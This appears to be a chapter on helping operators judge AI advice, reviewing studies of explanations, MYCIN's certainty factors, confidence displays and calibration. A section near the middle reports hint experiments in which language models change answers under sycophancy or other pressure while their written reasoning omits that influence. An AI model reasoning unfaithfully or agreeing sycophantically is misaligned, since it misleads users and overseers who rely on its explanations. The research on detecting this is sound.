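A heat map can expose a model that is using the wrong part of a case. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model they called Vicki, which answered questions about photographs. When asked the colour of a small object such as a soda can, Vicki might give the dominant colour in the picture. An operator would have good reason to doubt the answer if the heat map centred on the sofa behind the can, but a map centred on the can would not show that Vicki had identified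 its colour correctly.

The researchers tested whether such displays helped people predict Vicki's failures. They hired 280 people online and gave each one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some participants guessed whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some participants learned after each guess what Vicki had done. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

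Without feedback, people predicted success or failure correctly 62.7% of the time, only a little better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting success. Feedback during the first half raised this to about 75.8%, and raised correct guesses of Vicki's exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. Two kinds of heat map and a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers made no significant difference to either task, whether or not people also received feedback.

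The displays may have contained too little information. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict Vicki's failures. A network that received Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 possible answers was right 81% of the time, but one that received only the top five figures, which the bar chart showed people, was right 61.4% of the time. The researchers warn against comparing people with these networks, but the gap between the two networks suggests that the chart left out most of the useful information. The researchers also say that when they tried the tasks themselves, they easily imagined patterns in the explanations that were not there.

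This small study used seven questions and a model that is now very old, but later work on feature importance was not much more encouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 18 results from experiments with these explanations, including the income and apartment studies described earlier. In 17, people with the explanations did not outperform both unaided people and the AI alone. In the remaining one they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

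### Similar past cases

A program can also explain a classification by showing the most similar past cases. Suppose it classifies a mole as cancerous and displays the five photographs in its records that it treats as most similar, each with its biopsy result. The dermatologist has a reason to look again if four of the five moles were harmless, or if none of them looks much like her patient's, since a brittle program is more likely to fail on an unfamiliar case.

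The biopsy results come from outside the model, so Chen and colleagues' theorem does not apply, and this format can in principle help even someone who knows little about the task.

The explanation doesn't show what the program counted as "similar". It might have matched the photographs by their lighting, or by a ruler beside the mole. A dermatologist could notice this from the pictures, but not a difference that the records leave out, such as a patient's family history.

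Fok and Weld's list contains little evidence on whether showing examples helps. In one image classification study, people who used the system and saw similar examples did better than either people or the system alone. It is unclear whether the examples contributed, because the system's answers and confidence scores produced such a gain without them. Another image study, which combined heat maps with typical examples of each category, found no such gain.

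### Why this answer and not another

Kass and Finin borrow from philosophers the idea that every "why" question has a contrast class, a set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind. In a story they retell, a priest trying to reform the bank robber Willie Sutton asked him why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest was presumably asking why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

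Operators who doubt a system's answer often have another one in mind. A doctor who suspects streptococcus wants to know why the program ruled it out more than why it named *E. coli*. Scott and colleagues show how MYCIN handled this question. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program listed the only rule that could have identified it and showed that the rule required a round organism. When asked why it hadn't concluded that the organism was round, it showed that the organism was definitely rod-shaped. The doctor then knew that the exclusion depended on a single observation, and could check the slide again if that observation seemed doubtful.

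This format also gives an operator the best chance of finding a missing rule. In Davis's example, a doctor could have asked why the program had not identified the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. The program would have listed the rules that could lead to that conclusion and the condition that failed in each, and a specialist might have seen that none of them covered this patient. But the doctor would first have to think of that family of bacteria, which is harder for someone using the program for ideas.

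A system can instead choose the alternative itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this along with ordinary feature highlighting. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. All participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw one of these explanations:

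- the best support for the AI's answer
- the best support for the AI's answer and for its second choice
- the best support for the AI's answer, with support for its second choice added only when the AI's confidence was low

The support was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. After filtering, about 100 people remained in each condition of each task.

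On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over confidence alone on any of the three tasks. Explanations supporting the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped people correct the AI, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

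The contrast reduced people's tendency to follow the AI's mistakes. A review might open with praise and end with a complaint. If the program highlighted only the praise, a hurried reader could stop there, but highlighting both made the complaint harder to overlook. Accuracy still did not rise, perhaps because the AI was usually right even when its confidence was low. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of its 8 errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, but it was right on the other 18. An argument for the alternative makes people doubt all 25 answers, which helps only if they can pick out the 7 wrong ones.

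The logic explanations in the experiment were probably more misleading than usual because one of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same concise style, so that the arguments for wrong answers would sound like those for right ones. This might have been an unfair test of the explanation methods of 2020, but such arguments are closer to what a language model produces today.

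People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when, in uncertain cases, it came with a contrast highlighted by a human expert, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually add an explanation without being asked, and many now add links to web pages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 adults in the United States obscure factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, the researchers used ChatGPT and Perplexity to prepare an answer, which they showed to participants as the output of a fictional model named Theta.

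Each participant answered eight questions. Theta was wrong on four of them, but participants did not know this and received no feedback. Theta's answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The last column of the table shows the average across right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Followed Theta when right | Followed Theta when wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
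|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed.

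Explanations made participants more likely to follow Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Participants could not tell a good justification from a bad one. On a seven-point scale, they rated explanations of right answers 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made them less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a further question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it gave one.

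Showing sources without an explanation made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less. Designers want this pattern, but the gain was small. Participants who saw sources were right 52.6% of the time, and always agreeing with Theta would have scored 50%. They opened a link for only about 28% of the answers, and no more often for wrong answers than for right ones. The links were also better than many people see in practice. The researchers found them all real and relevant and mostly accurate, but cite an evaluation in which search engines built on language models frequently gave inaccurate sources.

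Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is just under half. Readers can catch this error with simple arithmetic, even if they know nothing about South America. People followed wrong answers less when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it contained none or when there was no explanation. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so readers could not catch the other nine errors this way. The researchers also did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

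### Fok and Weld's argument about checking

A link and a contradiction both let the reader test the answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations fail because they describe the system's process instead.

The paper's main example is a program that decides whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the program answers yes and highlights a path, a person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. This is faster than finding a path, which could mean exploring dozens of dead ends.

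A small calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let *s* be the time it takes to solve a problem, *v* the time it takes to check the program's answer, and *p* the share of answers that are right. A person who checks every answer and solves the problem only when the check fails needs on average

*v* + (1 − *p*)*s*,

which is less than *s* whenever *v* < *ps*. If a maze takes five minutes to solve and half a minute to check, and the program is right 80% of the time, the average is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 minutes. The person catches the program's mistakes and still saves more than two-thirds of the time. With a program that is right only half the time, the average is 3 minutes, which is still a saving. This fits Fok and Weld's observation that an explanation of this kind can help even if the program is less accurate than the person.

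Now suppose the program answers that the maze has no path. It can highlight a route that fails, but, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, this doesn't show that every other route fails too. To confirm the answer, a person has to explore the whole maze, which is the same work as solving it. The person therefore has to either trust the program or solve the maze alone. The argument is right that the highlighted route doesn't help here.

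I think the argument is slightly too strong for other tasks of this kind. Suppose a program adds up 40 amounts on an invoice. A clerk can check the total only by adding the amounts again, which takes as long as doing the sum without the program. If the two totals agree, both are probably right, and the clerk needs no explanation. If they disagree, an explanation such as a subtotal after every ten amounts is useful, because the clerk can see where the two sums first diverge and add up just those ten again. The subtotals make the disagreement much quicker to settle, though they don't make the total any quicker to check. An operator who works through each case independently could therefore benefit from an explanation even when the task has no quick check.

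Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in 5 of these, and in all 5 the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no explanation clearly produced such a gain. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and whether an explanation allows verification is sometimes a matter of opinion. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

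The list shows that the format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation works. Written reasons count as verifiable for trivia questions, because a reader can check a claim about history against a trusted source, but not for stock predictions, because nobody can look up next month's share price. Many decisions people want advice on, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant, also depend on future events.

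### Explanations that do not describe the process

An operator who cannot check an answer may still try to judge the reasoning behind it. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the system reached its output. MYCIN's trace was faithful because it displayed the rules the program had applied. Many explanations of learned models are approximations that a separate method computes afterwards.

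Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions. This is clearly right for the maze, since a valid path is valid however the program found it. But a judge can't check a prediction about a defendant this way. If the stated reasons are not the real ones, finding them sensible doesn't tell the judge whether the system relied on something irrelevant.

An explanation may not describe how an answer was produced. To get explanations of wrong answers, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked why it was correct. These explanations could not describe how a model had arrived at the answer, because the researchers had chosen it, but participants rated them as highly as the explanations of right answers.

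Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can expose errors such as a slip in arithmetic or a misreading of the question. The chain looks like a MYCIN trace, but it may leave out factors that affected the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, which they pick at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its written reasoning reflects this.

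*Lie to Me* (2026) reports results for several kinds of hint in a table that covers only cases where the hint influenced the answer. Another language model, Sonnet, judged whether the written reasoning was faithful about that influence.

| Type of hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
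| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning was unfaithful in about 30% of these cases. It was least faithful about the two kinds of hint that apply social pressure, consistency and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with people), and most faithful about the two that involve breaking rules. Some models did far worse than average. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning was faithful about sycophancy hints only 24.2% of the time, and Step-3.5-Flash's about consistency hints only 13.9%.

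The figure for sycophancy is the most worrying for an operator. Suppose a doctor mentions her suspected diagnosis when she asks a model for advice. The model may agree because she mentioned it, but list only clinical reasons in its explanation. She will think she has an independent second opinion when it is partly her own. An interface could avoid this by asking for the symptoms and test results without the doctor's guess.

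There is some dispute about what the hint tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for the hint's words can mislead when they do appear, because a model may mention the hint in a final check even though it played no part in the reasoning. An explanation can be accurate but incomplete. If a colleague's remark makes a doctor think of meningitis, and she confirms it from the patient's stiff neck and fever, those symptoms are real reasons for her diagnosis even if she never mentions the remark.

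An incomplete explanation can be as harmful to an operator as a false one if it omits an influence that would have made her doubt the answer. She can still check the facts and calculations in a model's written reasoning, and an error in them is a good reason to distrust the answer. But finding no errors does not show that nothing improper influenced the answer.

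## Showing the system's uncertainty

An operator who can't check an answer and finds nothing wrong with the reasoning would still like to know how likely the answer is to be right. MYCIN gave each conclusion a number that looked like this probability. Doctors could easily have misread it, and some of the people who supplied the numbers seem to have misunderstood them too.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

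The 0.3 in Rule 184 is a certainty factor, which measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a conclusion. Certainty factors range from −1 to 1. A positive factor means the evidence supports the conclusion, a negative one means it counts against the conclusion, and 0 means it makes no difference.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book about the project, recounts why they needed such a scale. The specialists kept saying that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a diagnosis, so the program had to grade evidence and add it up. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

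*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule is 0.4 short of certainty, and the second adds half of that. The total can never pass 1, but it approaches 1 quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each bring it to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

Contrary evidence was harder to handle. At first MYCIN totalled the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a diagnosis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then pull it down to 0.199. The program treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one finding could cancel all the others. In about 1977 the team adopted a new formula for factors of opposite sign,

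(*x* + *y*)/(1 − min(|*x*|, |*y*|)),

which gives 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99, for the same evidence. A doctor would have seen a nearly certain diagnosis where the older version reported nothing worth mentioning.

### Why a certainty factor is not a probability

The original definition of a positive certainty factor, which Horvitz and Heckerman (1985) discuss in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, is

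(probability after the evidence − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, shows what can happen when someone uses it to rank diagnoses. Suppose a patient may have either or both of two conditions:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Certainty factor |
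|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Condition B | 20% | 80% | 0.75 |

Condition B has the higher factor because the evidence changed its probability more, but condition A is still more likely. Negative factors are just as easy to misread. If a condition starts at 80% and the evidence against it has a factor of −0.2, its probability falls to 64%, so the patient still probably has the condition.

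A doctor would have to combine a factor with how likely the condition was beforehand to get a probability. Fischhoff reports that people find this difficult, and that their most common error is to focus on the specific information and neglect what usually happens. Most readers would probably take a factor of 0.75 to mean a 75% chance.

That reading does little harm when a conclusion starts out very unlikely, because the factor is then almost equal to the probability. MYCIN's main task was to choose among many organisms, each unlikely before the tests came back. But the program used the same scale for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a probability of at least 50% from the start. Horvitz and Heckerman add that MYCIN's specialists supplied probabilities where the program's formulas required changes in belief.

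The number also depended on how the rules were written. Suppose any of three findings supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.4, and a patient has all three. A single rule for "A or B or C" gives 0.4, but with a separate rule for each finding, the combining formula gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

The formula treats each rule's factor as fixed, whatever evidence has already come in. Horvitz and Heckerman show that this conflicts with the definition. If a disease has a probability of 1%, a finding that multiplies the odds by 99 raises the probability to 50%, which is a factor of about 0.5. If other evidence had already brought the probability to 50%, the same finding would raise it to 99%, a factor of 0.98, so no single factor fits both cases. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985) proposed keeping the combining formula and changing the definition to fit it. Heckerman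 and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks instead, which have a firm basis in probability theory.

Some factors also included a judgement about what was at stake. In patients with burns, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, to make sure that the treatment covered it. A doctor who saw a high factor therefore could not tell whether the organism was likely or just dangerous to miss. A low factor could also mean either that the evidence was known to be weak or that the rule's author was unsure how strong it was.

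The MYCIN team answered all this well by pointing out that the program gave excellent advice. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser scales. With only multiples of 0.2 allowed, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. Even with only 0, 0.5 and 1 allowed, the treatment changed in only three cases, although the list of organisms changed in nine. One drug often works against many organisms, so the treatment could be right even when the factors were poor.

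This is a better defense of the program than of displaying its numbers to doctors. A doctor deciding whether to override a recommendation needs a number that is meaningful on its own, and the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 meant very little.

### Different reasons for being unsure

Even a true probability can leave an operator unsure what to do next. Suppose the program that classifies moles gives each of three photographs a 60% chance of showing cancer. The first photograph is blurred, so the dermatologist should take another. The second is sharp, but 60% of the moles that look like this one turn out to be cancerous. Another photograph would not help, so she should do a biopsy. The third shows a rare skin disease that was missing from the program's training examples, so she should ignore the 60%, which does not apply to this patient.

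*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard names for two of these kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from unpredictability in the thing itself, as with a coin toss or the sharp photograph. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training examples can reduce it. A blurred photograph may involve both, because the blur hides important features and may also make the photograph unlike anything in the training set.

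A single figure doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from, because different causes can produce the same value. MYCIN let doctors qualify their own answers. Asked whether an earlier dose had been adequate, a doctor could reply "Yes (0.7)". If a rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 used that reply, the conclusion received 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A definite "yes" and a rule with a factor of 0.56 would have given the same result. Looking up the dose might help in the first case but not in the second, where the doctor is already sure of her answer.

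One remedy is to show how much evidence a probability is based on. The estimated chance that a mole is cancerous is 60% whether 3 of 5 similar moles were cancerous or 600 of 1,000 were, but the larger sample makes the estimate far more reliable. Tomsett and colleagues describe a method called evidential learning, in which a model produces an amount of evidence for each category instead of only a probability. A low total is a warning that the case is unfamiliar, whichever category has the most evidence.

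### High confidence on unfamiliar cases

Without such a method, a system may report its highest confidence on exactly the cases it was never built for. A very simple classifier shows how. Suppose it separates vans from trucks by their length *L* in metres, and calculates its confidence that a vehicle is a truck as

1/(1 + *e*^(6 − *L*)).

The program is 50% confident that a vehicle 6 metres long is a truck, 73% confident at 7 metres, and 88% confident at 8 metres. All its training examples were between 4 and 8 metres long. If it is given a railway carriage 16 metres long, it classifies the carriage as a truck with 99.995% confidence.

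The formula measures how far a case lies from the line between the two categories, and the carriage lies very far from it. The formula doesn't measure how far a case lies from the training examples. The program also has to divide 100% between "van" and "truck", so it can't report that the object is neither. More complex models do not always behave like this, but a designer can't assume that confidence will fall when a case is strange.

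Rule-based programs had a similar weakness. The gap that Davis left in MYCIN did not make its conclusion less certain, because Rule 184 counted the unknown category as part of the evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

Tomsett and colleagues describe a hypothetical military analyst who uses a program to identify enemy vehicles from a camera feed when the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern. A program that estimated its epistemic uncertainty separately could warn the analyst not to trust its classification. They argue that an explanation alone might mislead the analyst, because a model's explanation of an image unlike its training data may be meaningless. They also say that estimating this uncertainty reliably is a difficult problem that researchers have not fully solved.

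A system's calibration also holds only for cases like those used to check it. A reported confidence of 90% is not dependable for an unfamiliar case, and it doesn't help the operator notice that the case is unfamiliar.

### Numbers, frequencies and words

In NASA's expert-system literature of the 1980s, Potter's *Interfacing the Expert* questions whether systems should show people probabilities. It cites research suggesting that users, experts and the engineers who build the systems do not easily understand them. Potter compares three forms that a weather program's report could take: a number (a 75% chance of rain), a phrase (rain is likely) and an instruction to carry an umbrella. Users have to decide how seriously to take the threat if they get the number or the phrase, but not if they get the instruction. Potter then imagines a patient with a 10% chance of a life-threatening disease. The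 odds are lower than for the rain but the stakes are much higher, and telling the patient the odds might not be enough. The interface has to prompt action without causing undue alarm.

He is right that people need more than a probability to make a decision, but an instruction leaves out the information an operator needs to disagree with it. Someone told to take an umbrella can't tell whether the program expects rain or considers a small chance of rain worth guarding against. The extra weight for *Pseudomonas* created the same confusion. Showing the probability and the recommendation separately would be safer.

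Later experiments only partly support the doubt about numbers. A bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers did not help people predict its failures, but people did respond to the model's confidence in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The display gave this confidence as a frequency, for example that the model's prediction was correct "8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Zhang and colleagues chose this form because earlier work had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. This agrees with Fischhoff's summary of the psychology of the time, according to which people are quite good at keeping track of how often things happen. But the experiment did not compare frequencies with percentages, so we can't tell whether people responded because of the wording.

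People could also have used the display sensibly without understanding probability. They only had to know that 9 is more than 6 to follow the model more at 9 out of 10 than at 6 out of 10. Deciding whether 6 out of 10 is better than their own judgement is harder.

Zhang and colleagues rounded each figure to the nearest tenth, so the display would show a confidence of 96% as "10 times out of 10". A reader could reasonably take that as a guarantee, although the model would be wrong in about 1 in 25 such cases.

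Verbal phrases are vaguer than numbers, but people can put them in order. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people language-model answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates rose with the confidence expressed, for all three models and both kinds of question.

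A phrase such as "somewhat sure" could mean anything from 50% to 80%, which is a problem when an operator's decision depends on the difference. But words can show why the system is uncertain, which a percentage alone cannot. Tomsett and colleagues note that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" when they lack knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" when the outcome itself is unpredictable. An interface could do the same, since a dermatologist would respond differently to "I'm not sure that this is a mole" than to "there is a 60% chance that this mole is cancerous."

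### Lists of answers and abstention

A system can also express uncertainty by giving more than one answer. MYCIN ranked possible organisms by certainty factor and cut off the list at the largest gap between factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that there would have been reason to doubt the program's choice if it had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

A system with reliable probabilities can build such a list by adding answers, the most likely first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. If four possible answers have probabilities of 70%, 22%, 5% and 3%, the list contains two of them, while probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% produce a list of three. The length of the list shows how uncertain the case is without the operator having to interpret a percentage, but it doesn't show why the case is uncertain. If the system has never learned the right answer,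 the list may be short but contain only wrong answers.

The value of a list depends on what the operator can do with it. A list suited MYCIN because a doctor could often treat all the listed organisms with one drug. Potter argued that lists suit users who are expert enough to choose among the possibilities, but that other users may be unable to. For them, he thought, a list might reduce the developer's liability but make the system less effective. He reported no experiment, but his argument is consistent with Bansal, Wu and colleagues' later study of beer and book reviews, in which showing support for the AI's second choice did not make people more accurate.

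A system abstains when it gives no answer because its confidence is too low. MYCIN did this internally with a cut-off at 0.2, which its team argued about. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, gave many small clinical signs factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 and relied on the formula to combine them. Clancey objected that nobody was sure how 0.05 differed from 0.1, yet the cut-off made the difference decisive. "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing," he wrote. A diagnosis at 0.19 counted as unknown, but one more sign worth only 0.02 would raise it to 0.206 and bring it into consideration.

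When a system abstains, operators similarly lose answers that were probably right but fell just below the limit. This loss can be large. In the simulation described earlier, a model had to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Abstention also leaves the hardest cases to the operator, which improves the result only if the operator does better on them than the system would have.

### Confidence scores and income predictions

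Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to give a confidence display every chance to help. Because a good model has low confidence on few cases in an ordinary sample, they took eight cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%. The model was therefore right on only 75% of these cases, although it scored 84% on ordinary test data. The researchers also checked that its confidence was well calibrated. Each of the 72 participants practised on 20 people from the census data and then judged 40 more. Participants gave their own answer first, and half then saw the model's confidence.

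Participants who saw no confidence figure relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. Those who saw the figure relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, and perhaps a little less when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer. This is good evidence that people can adjust their trust from case to case when a display shows the model's confidence.

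People's final answers were still no more accurate, probably because they also found the cases hard when the model was unsure. They were less accurate than the model in every confidence band (65% against 75% overall), although the gap was smaller in the lowest bands. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change. Having the model abstain below a confidence threshold would have made the results worse, whatever the threshold.

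To give half of the participants an advantage, Zhang and colleagues had them use a model that lacked the person's marital status, the most important single feature. These participants knew they had information that the model did not, but this did not help either. The extra information may have been worth too little, since the model was still right 83% of the time on test data without it.

A follow-up with nine new participants replaced the confidence figure with a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. These participants relied on the model about equally at every level of the model's confidence, as people with no display had done, although a chart with no strong contributions could in principle have warned them that the model was uncertain. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but showing the confidence figure clearly worked better in this task than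 expecting people to infer confidence from an explanation.

### What readers infer from a language model's prose

Most users of language models see no confidence figure and have to infer one from the text. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well users do this, using multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects and short-answer trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". They then had the model explain its answer in writing.

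In the first experiment, 122 people saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the model's probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares how well their estimates and the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
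|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging answers to multiple-choice questions about it.

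Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour text that sounds more convincing than it should. Alternatively, once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

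The second experiment varied the length of the reply as well as its opening phrase. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The briefest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and the phrase. Readers were more confident in short explanations than in the briefest replies, and more confident still in long ones. But the added length didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An interface designer could take this as a reason to show a brief answer first and let users ask for the rest.

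Both figures are low partly because the phrases in this experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence. A reader might see "I am sure" above an answer to which the model had given a low probability. To simulate phrases that reflected the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment, though a gap remained. The researchers chose the cut-offs between phrases to suit the data, but they report that the results did not depend much on the exact values.

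With the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence did not make these choices more accurate. Participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They were better able to tell which answers were doubtful, but they did not know enough to correct them.

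All three models are now old, and newer ones may express themselves differently. Asking a model to state its confidence isn't reliable, because the figure can be far too high, as GPT-4.1's was in the collaborative task described earlier. The systems in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Because results vary between systems, designers have to test stated confidence on their own model and task before showing it to anyone.

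### When a calibrated number should change a decision

The two experiments had the same disappointing result, and a little arithmetic explains it. Take a question with two possible answers. Let *c* be the chance that the system is right on this case and *h* the chance that the operator's own answer is right, and suppose that their errors on cases of this kind are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that they disagree and the operator is right is *h*(1 − *c*), and the chance that they disagree and the system is right is *c*(1 − *h*). The operator should therefore override when

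*h*(1 − *c*) > *c*(1 − *h*), which simplifies to *h* > *c*.

When an operator who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a system that reports 60% confidence, the operator should override it and will be right in 61% of such cases. If the system reports 90%, the operator will be right in only 21% of disagreements. Operators therefore have to compare the reported figure with their own chance of being right on the same case, because a low figure alone doesn't justify an override.

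A calibrated display may never affect this comparison, because a display can be calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect advice. If it shows 80% for every case, like Anna's estimates, our operator, who is right 70% of the time, should always accept the advice, and would do the same without the display.

Now suppose the display does distinguish cases the system is more likely to get right. The system reports 98% confidence on half the cases and 62% on the other half, and is right that often, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. The table shows two operators who are both right 70% of the time overall. One is equally accurate on all cases, and the other is less accurate on the same cases as the system.

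| | System | Operator equally good at all cases | Operator who finds the same cases difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence half | 98% | 70% | 85% |
| Low-confidence half | 62% | 70% | 55% |
| Best result from using the more accurate partner in each half | | 84% | 80% |

The first operator gains four percentage points by taking over when the system's confidence is low. The second gains nothing because the system is the better choice in both halves. This resembles the income experiment, where people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence.

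The second operator could still gain by knowing which of the difficult cases they understood. But people are often overconfident about their own knowledge, and an accurate confidence display can then do harm. If the second operator wrongly expects to be right 70% of the time on every case, they will take over when the display shows 62%. Accuracy in the low-confidence half then drops from 62% to 55%, and overall accuracy from 80% to 76.5%. Without the display, the same operator might have accepted all the advice and been right 80% of the time.

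Low confidence is more useful to such an operator as a signal to get new information than as a signal to rely on their own first answer. The dermatologist with an ambiguous photograph can order a biopsy instead of choosing between the program's guess and her own.

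## Describing where the system fails and teaching it to operators

A confidence figure gives an operator information about one case at a time. A developer can also tell operators in advance which kinds of case the system gets wrong, just as the gas sensor's label states its temperature limit. The operator then knows part of the error boundary without discovering it themselves. But somebody has to find the failures first, and people who look through a system's knowledge are surprisingly bad at noticing what is missing.

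### A diagram with missing branches

In their 1978 paper *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a version without three of the named branches. Anyone who allowed for the omission would have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

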